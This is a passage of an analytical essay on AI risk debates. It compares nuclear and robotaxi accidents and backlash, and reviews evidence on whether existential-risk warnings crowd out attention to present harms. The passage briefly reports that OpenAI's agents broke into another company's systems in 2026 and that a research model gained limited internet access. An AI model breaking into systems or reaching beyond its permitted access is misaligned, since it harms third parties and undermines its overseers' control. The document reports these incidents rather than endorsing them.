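Russell's phrase "severely curtailed" seems fair for Chernobyl and Fukushima but doubtful for Three Mile Island. His "about a tenth" accurately describes the decline but is a poor measure of the accidents' effect, because much of that decline had begun before Chernobyl.

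### The opposite lesson

Others conclude from the same history that fear of nuclear power did more harm than nuclear power itself. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, made this argument in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* (2023). The anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world. Aaronson thinks that by burying nuclear power in bureaucracy and driving up its cost, they made the world burn more fossil fuel and so contributed to climate change. He takes this as a reason for people who oppose AI to be less sure of themselves.

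The best evidence for this view comes from Germany. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost of closing the reactors at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. They used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost output. An earlier version of the paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion and gave a figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes. The published costs are considerably lower, but the researchers still conclude that the phase-out would be worthwhile only to someone who greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

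In Japan the harm came partly through prices. Matthew Neidell and colleagues, in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), found that when the reactors stopped, electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more people died in very cold weather. They estimate that these additional deaths outnumbered those from the accident.

Estimates for the whole world are much less reliable. Makarin and colleagues calculate that the slowdown after Chernobyl took 318 million years of life through air pollution, 141 million of them in the United States. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports their research as showing that the extra pollution killed more people than the meltdown "by several orders of magnitude". The researchers say that nobody should take the figure literally, and they decline to judge whether the world is worse off overall,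 because they can't put a value on the meltdowns that may have been avoided. The American part of the estimate is especially weak if Koomey and Hultman are right that orders had already dried up.

Still, the general point about proportion seems correct. Chernobyl did great harm. Scientific American gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts spending on clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars. But coal kills more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting the accidents. And Three Mile Island, which turned many Americans against nuclear power, exposed the average person living nearby to less extra radiation than people get from natural sources in two days.

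#### Prevention or calm?

Russell and Aaronson agree that accidents can deprive people of a technology's benefits. Russell wants to prevent the accidents, while people who share Aaronson's reading want a calmer response to them. These goals are compatible, but they lead to different advice about warnings. If accidents are the main problem, engineers should talk about what might go wrong as early as possible. Pinker argued against Russell in 2020 that some of that talk may do harm, which matters more if the main problem is panic.

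Fukushima partly supports Russell's argument. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and faced waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre sea wall. It shut down safely, and people took shelter there. Fukushima Daiichi had a 5.7-metre wall and kept its backup generators in unsealed basements. Japan's independent investigation concluded that the accident was man-made and should have been foreseen and prevented. Whether or not the public overreacted, a higher wall would have cost far less than the accident and its aftermath.

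Engineers also have more control over preventing accidents than over public opinion. One reader discussing Aaronson's argument on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, wrote that no political argument could persuade a society to accept "a few chernobyls every decade", even if the trade-off were rational. Another pointed out that nuclear power looks safe today partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly. That makes it hard to know how many accidents a faster-growing, less regulated industry would have had.

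But Russell's remedy can also do harm. Rules that make reactors safer can make them too expensive to build, and the world then burns more coal. A backlash can also make the remaining plants more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates instead of replacing them, and that older reactors had more accidents.

### Cruise and Waymo

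Self-driving cars, Zuckerberg's own example, are a closer comparison. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Regulators said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information by failing to tell them properly about the dragging. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

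This looks like a backlash of the kind Russell describes, but it mostly affected one company. Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept its permits and expanded to more than 250,000 paid rides a week by the spring of 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that, over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers on similar roads, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The study is the company's own, and 57 million miles is too few to measure deaths separately, since human drivers in America kill roughly one person per 80 million miles. But the differences are large enough that the safer cars Zuckerberg spoke of do seem to exist now.

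The Cruise case partly supports both sides. Cruise lost its whole business after an accident and a failure to be open about it, which fits Russell's second reason. But the public kept the benefit, because another company was offering the same service with a better record. General Motors also gave commercial reasons for its decision, including the time and money needed to expand and growing competition, so the accident may have only hastened the end of a business that was losing money heavily.

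Nuclear power had less protection of this kind. People tend to judge reactors as a group, and the Chernobyl accident in Ukraine changed opinion in countries with quite different designs. In Finland, for example, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35% to 22% after the accident. It isn't clear whether the public would blame an AI accident on one developer, whose competitors might then gain customers, or on AI in general, which would hurt every developer, including careful ones.

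The first large security incidents involving AI agents have had limited effects so far. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and paused work on its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. But OpenAI still released new models that month, so the disruption has been far smaller than it was for Japan's reactors.

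With so few cases, nobody can estimate how likely an AI accident is to cause a lasting backlash. Russell also chose nuclear power because it had suffered one. Airlines have kept growing despite many fatal crashes, and starting with them instead would make accidents seem to matter much less. The nuclear and Cruise cases do show that a backlash can happen, and that an industry can lose far more from it than preventing the accident would have cost.

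### An accident as the route to regulation

By 2025 Russell was talking about Chernobyl differently. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, he told Whitworth about a conversation with the head of an AI company, whom he didn't name. The executive believed that competition prevented any one company from slowing down, and that only governments could stop the race but wouldn't do so without "a Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell suggested that this might be, for example, an attack on financial markets that causes a global recession, or a small engineered pandemic. According to Russell, the executive saw such a disaster as the best outcome to hope for, because without regulation a much bigger one would follow.

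This is a second-hand report of one person's prediction, and California had already regulated robotaxis without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. But the prediction complicates the argument of *Human Compatible*, which treats Chernobyl only as a warning. In the executive's view, a comparable accident could save people from something worse, even if it delayed AI's benefits.

After a backlash, people can still change their minds, as Belgium's parliament did. They can also overreact, so Aaronson's advice to stay calm is useful. If they lose control of superintelligence, they have no chance to respond. Alexander replied to Aaronson with a similar point, that most technologies are good bets but nobody should stake everything on one. Nuclear history gives some idea of how a backlash unfolds, but it offers almost no evidence about how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, because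 no accident at a power station could have killed everyone.

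## Does talk of long-term risk crowd out present harms? Surveys and experiments

Etzioni complained that warnings about AI leave out the good it can do. Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, the distraction claim, which is that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance and job loss. These critics tend to be much less impressed with AI than Etzioni or Zuckerberg, but both complaints rest on an assumption that researchers can test, that thinking about one danger leaves less room for thinking about something else.

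### Who makes the distraction claim

The claim is about as old as the benefits objection. A few weeks after Etzioni's article appeared, Baum (2016) quoted Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

The worry that talk of long-term risk crowds out present harms spread in 2023, after the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training AI more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, but the paper's authors promptly distanced themselves from the letter. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Timnit Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy it. The authors agreed with some of the letter's proposals,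 such as watermarks for synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them as saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring "active harms right now" a privilege, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors thought the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price quotes this reasoning to dispute it (Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*).

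The claim came back in September 2026, after a young researcher, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within days the heads of both companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Lennard objects to promises of salvation as well as warnings of doom, and so isn't asking for talk of benefits instead. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), argues that the industry imposed the story of doom, and that its leaders imply AI is dangerous because their special genius produced it. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse.

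These critics may be right about the companies' motives but wrong about the effect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds several gaps in the argument. For example, anyone who claims that talk of extinction distracts people by creating hype and investment has to show that it did create them. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it could have led to both the investment and the fear. Still, according to the paper, some distraction is possible when people discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down current harms.

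Russell writes about present harms as well as long-term risk. Chapter 4 of *Human Compatible* covers surveillance, drones, deepfakes, biased algorithms, job losses and social media. Scott Alexander made the reverse complaint in *Book Review: Human Compatible* (2020), that Russell makes too much of present harms. He thought that deepfakes had so far led to nothing worse than teenagers making pornography, that nobody had shown algorithms to be more biased than people in general, and that the evidence didn't show automation destroying jobs. Russell accepts most of these objections, but a less careful reader would miss this and just be alarmed.

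Alexander thought the chapter works because people who already believe that AI causes trouble will more easily accept that more powerful AI could cause more. But he worried that if the present harms later looked silly, nobody would believe the warning about superintelligence. His deepfake example is weak, since deepfake pornography seriously harms the people it depicts. But if he is right about how the book persuades its readers, Russell's discussions of present harms and long-term risk reinforce each other.

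### Mars and the asteroid

Andrew Ng, who helped start Google Brain, made the best-known argument for putting off concerns about superintelligence. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes him saying that worrying about killer robots is like "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". In the same talk he predicted that robots would take people's jobs, so he wasn't dismissing every worry about AI. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* reports that he had earlier told an interviewer he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he worked on to the disasters that Musk and Stephen Hawking described.

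Russell replies that a distant risk can still need work now, because when to start depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thinks Ng chose the wrong comparison, because the world is already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell compares this to preparing to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe there.

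Russell's asteroid analogy answers the objection that superintelligence is too far off to worry about, but Ng had another reason for not worrying about it. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, quote him asking how anyone could "productively worry" about a planet where nobody has set foot. Engineers preparing for an asteroid would know roughly what they had to deflect, but in 2016 nobody knew what a superintelligent machine would look like. Russell's better answer is that researchers could already see a fault in the standard model, its fixed objective, and start replacing it. Ng's question has also become easier to answer because researchers can now study agents that have broken into another company's systems.

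Ng has also changed his emphasis. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng now accuses the industry of stoking fear to gain publicity and shape regulation. In 2023, Ng told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction was about one in 10 million over a century.

That number happens to match a threshold that Price suggests. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. He uses the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. If Ng's estimate is right, setting the risk aside is roughly consistent with Price's rule. But Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the probability of extinction within the next decade above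 10%, which is at least a million times higher. Price would also ask how likely Ng is to be mistaken, since relying on his estimate would require extraordinary confidence about a technology that has surprised most of its forecasters.

### When "long-term" means a few years

Several writers reject the choice between present harms and long-term risks. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), call it a mistake to see the two as disconnected, because policies and collaborations set up now could affect what happens much later. Price adds that regulators will have to deal with both.

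Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause problems because they can refer to how capable the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, or how extreme they are. These don't always coincide. For example, a biased algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations. People who sort every issue into one of two camps tend to neglect problems like this.

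Shorter forecasts have since made the labels even more confusing. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) proposed dropping "long-term" because estimates of when AI might rival humans had fallen from decades to less than ten years. Coxon wrote in 2026 that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If they are right, many people who now worry about losing their jobs to AI face both dangers within the same few years.

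In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, the disagreement used to be partly about time and is now mostly about certainty. Ng's Mars remark suggested that the problem was too distant to work on, but he now calls it "much more science fiction than science". Russell's asteroid analogy works less well against this newer objection, because everyone in it agrees that the asteroid exists.

Häggström, who says that his own sympathies are mostly with work on existential risk, found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. He had expected the hostility between the camps to be more symmetrical. He also argues that the people making these calls might be mistaken about their own interests. If the amount of attention for AI's dangers is fixed, more for extinction means less for bias. But alarm about extinction could also increase the total by making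 people take AI's dangers more seriously, and some of the extra attention could go to bias, so evidence is needed to show which effect is larger.

### An experiment on 10,800 people

The best evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

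The researchers assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short opening texts, each group on a different topic: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

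The frightening headlines somewhat raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table shows the changes in those ratings. The p-values allow for the large number of comparisons, and researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

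| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
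| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only clearly significant one. Reading about extinction seems to have made people slightly more worried in general, if it had any effect.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which only just misses statistical significance. A fall is what the distraction claim predicts, and this one is the largest change in the table. But the third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi can reasonably say they found no consistent distraction, but their paper's title is a little more definite than this part of the data supports.

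The ratings also need careful interpretation. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they took the question literally, since existential risks include the end of humanity. Someone can also give both bias and extinction a nine on a rating scale, while a newspaper has to choose which to put on its limited front page.

The choice of control group matters for the same reason. The main comparison is between people who read about extinction and people who read nothing, but critics such as Lennard worry about a reader who sees an article on extinction instead of one on surveillance. That crowding out would happen when an editor chooses the article, before the reader sees anything. The experiments also measured opinions after a single exposure to a few short texts, not after months of coverage.

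Other studies of individual readers support the same conclusion. Häggström cites an experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who had first read about existential risk became more supportive of dealing with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the harm is personal, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. They think campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If they are right, people who warn about extinction have more trouble holding an audience than people who warn about present harms.

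### Money and laws

Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against the claim that talk of long-term risk distracts individual readers from present harms. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funders and governments do have to choose between the two, and the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The record since 2023 doesn't look much like crowding out. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Häggström concludes from early data that attention and resources for such work rose substantially during the rest of 2023, though he warns that too much else was changing to say why. ChatGPT had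 made all AI issues more prominent, and work on present harms might have received even more support without the talk of extinction.

The strongest evidence for crowding out is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other forums were better suited to bias and misinformation. But a 2025 article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted that policymakers had moved away from existential risk at that year's summit in Paris. The article supported the shift, arguing that when resources are limited, policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

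That is a better argument than the distraction claim, because anyone who makes it admits there is a trade-off and defends one side of it. But it depends on how likely and how bad each risk is, which is what Ng and Hubinger disagree about.

Legislators can also address present harms and long-term risks in one law. Constantin points out that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists disinformation and accidents in critical infrastructure alongside loss of control. American voters seem to want something similar. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

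### Do warnings hide the benefits?

Etzioni may have a point, because people often judge a technology by whether they have a good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Someone with a bad feeling tends to rate the technology's risks high and its benefits low, even if the two have little to do with each other. In experiments that Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, telling people about a technology's risks often changed their opinion of its benefits too, although they had learned nothing new about the benefits.

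High risks and high benefits often go together, as Russell's first reason implies. But the affect heuristic leads people to judge riskier things as less beneficial. A warning about AI could therefore make AI seem less useful, even if the person giving it thinks AI could be enormously useful. Neither of Russell's reasons addresses this possibility.

The heuristic also works in reverse, so telling people about a technology's benefits tends to make them think it is safer. If that holds for AI, whataboutery about safer cars and better diagnosis could make the danger feel smaller without giving any evidence that it is.

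Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide some evidence on AI. In the third, participants thought AI was more capable of producing benefits than existential catastrophe, and that the benefits were more likely. They describe people's view of benefits and immediate risks as balanced. But their article focuses on distraction and doesn't report how much the headlines about extinction changed ratings of the benefits, which would be the most direct test. Their data are public, so someone else could calculate this.

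Polls give a more negative picture. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), majorities saw risks in AI in October 2026, and fewer people saw benefits.

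But people who are more concerned than excited haven't necessarily forgotten the benefits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which reviews earlier surveys, interprets the large middle group as either ambivalent or balanced. More specific questions also get more mixed answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances from AI but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it. These mixed views are hard to explain if one bad feeling determines everything people think about AI. They also suggest that many people accept some delay in AI's benefits without rejecting the technology.

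The September polls are especially useful because they followed Coxon's resignation post, which had reached 150 million views and was one of the most widely seen warnings about AI ever made. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found later that month that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that many people still expected big benefits even as concern rose. Those expectations may have fallen after the warnings, and the national figures can't show whether the people who worried most were also the ones who expected the least benefit.

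YouGov also found that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If that gap widens, people may start to judge AI by which party is worried about it, much as Russell feared when he wrote about tribalism.

None of this evidence shows how often warnings about AI leave out its benefits, so it can't test Etzioni's original statement. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins studied British headlines about AI in 2023, and Hoes and Gilardi cite their work as evidence that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. But a headline is too short to show whether the article below it mentions medicine or safer cars. A fair count would need to cover whole articles and also check how many enthusiastic articles about AI leave out the risks.
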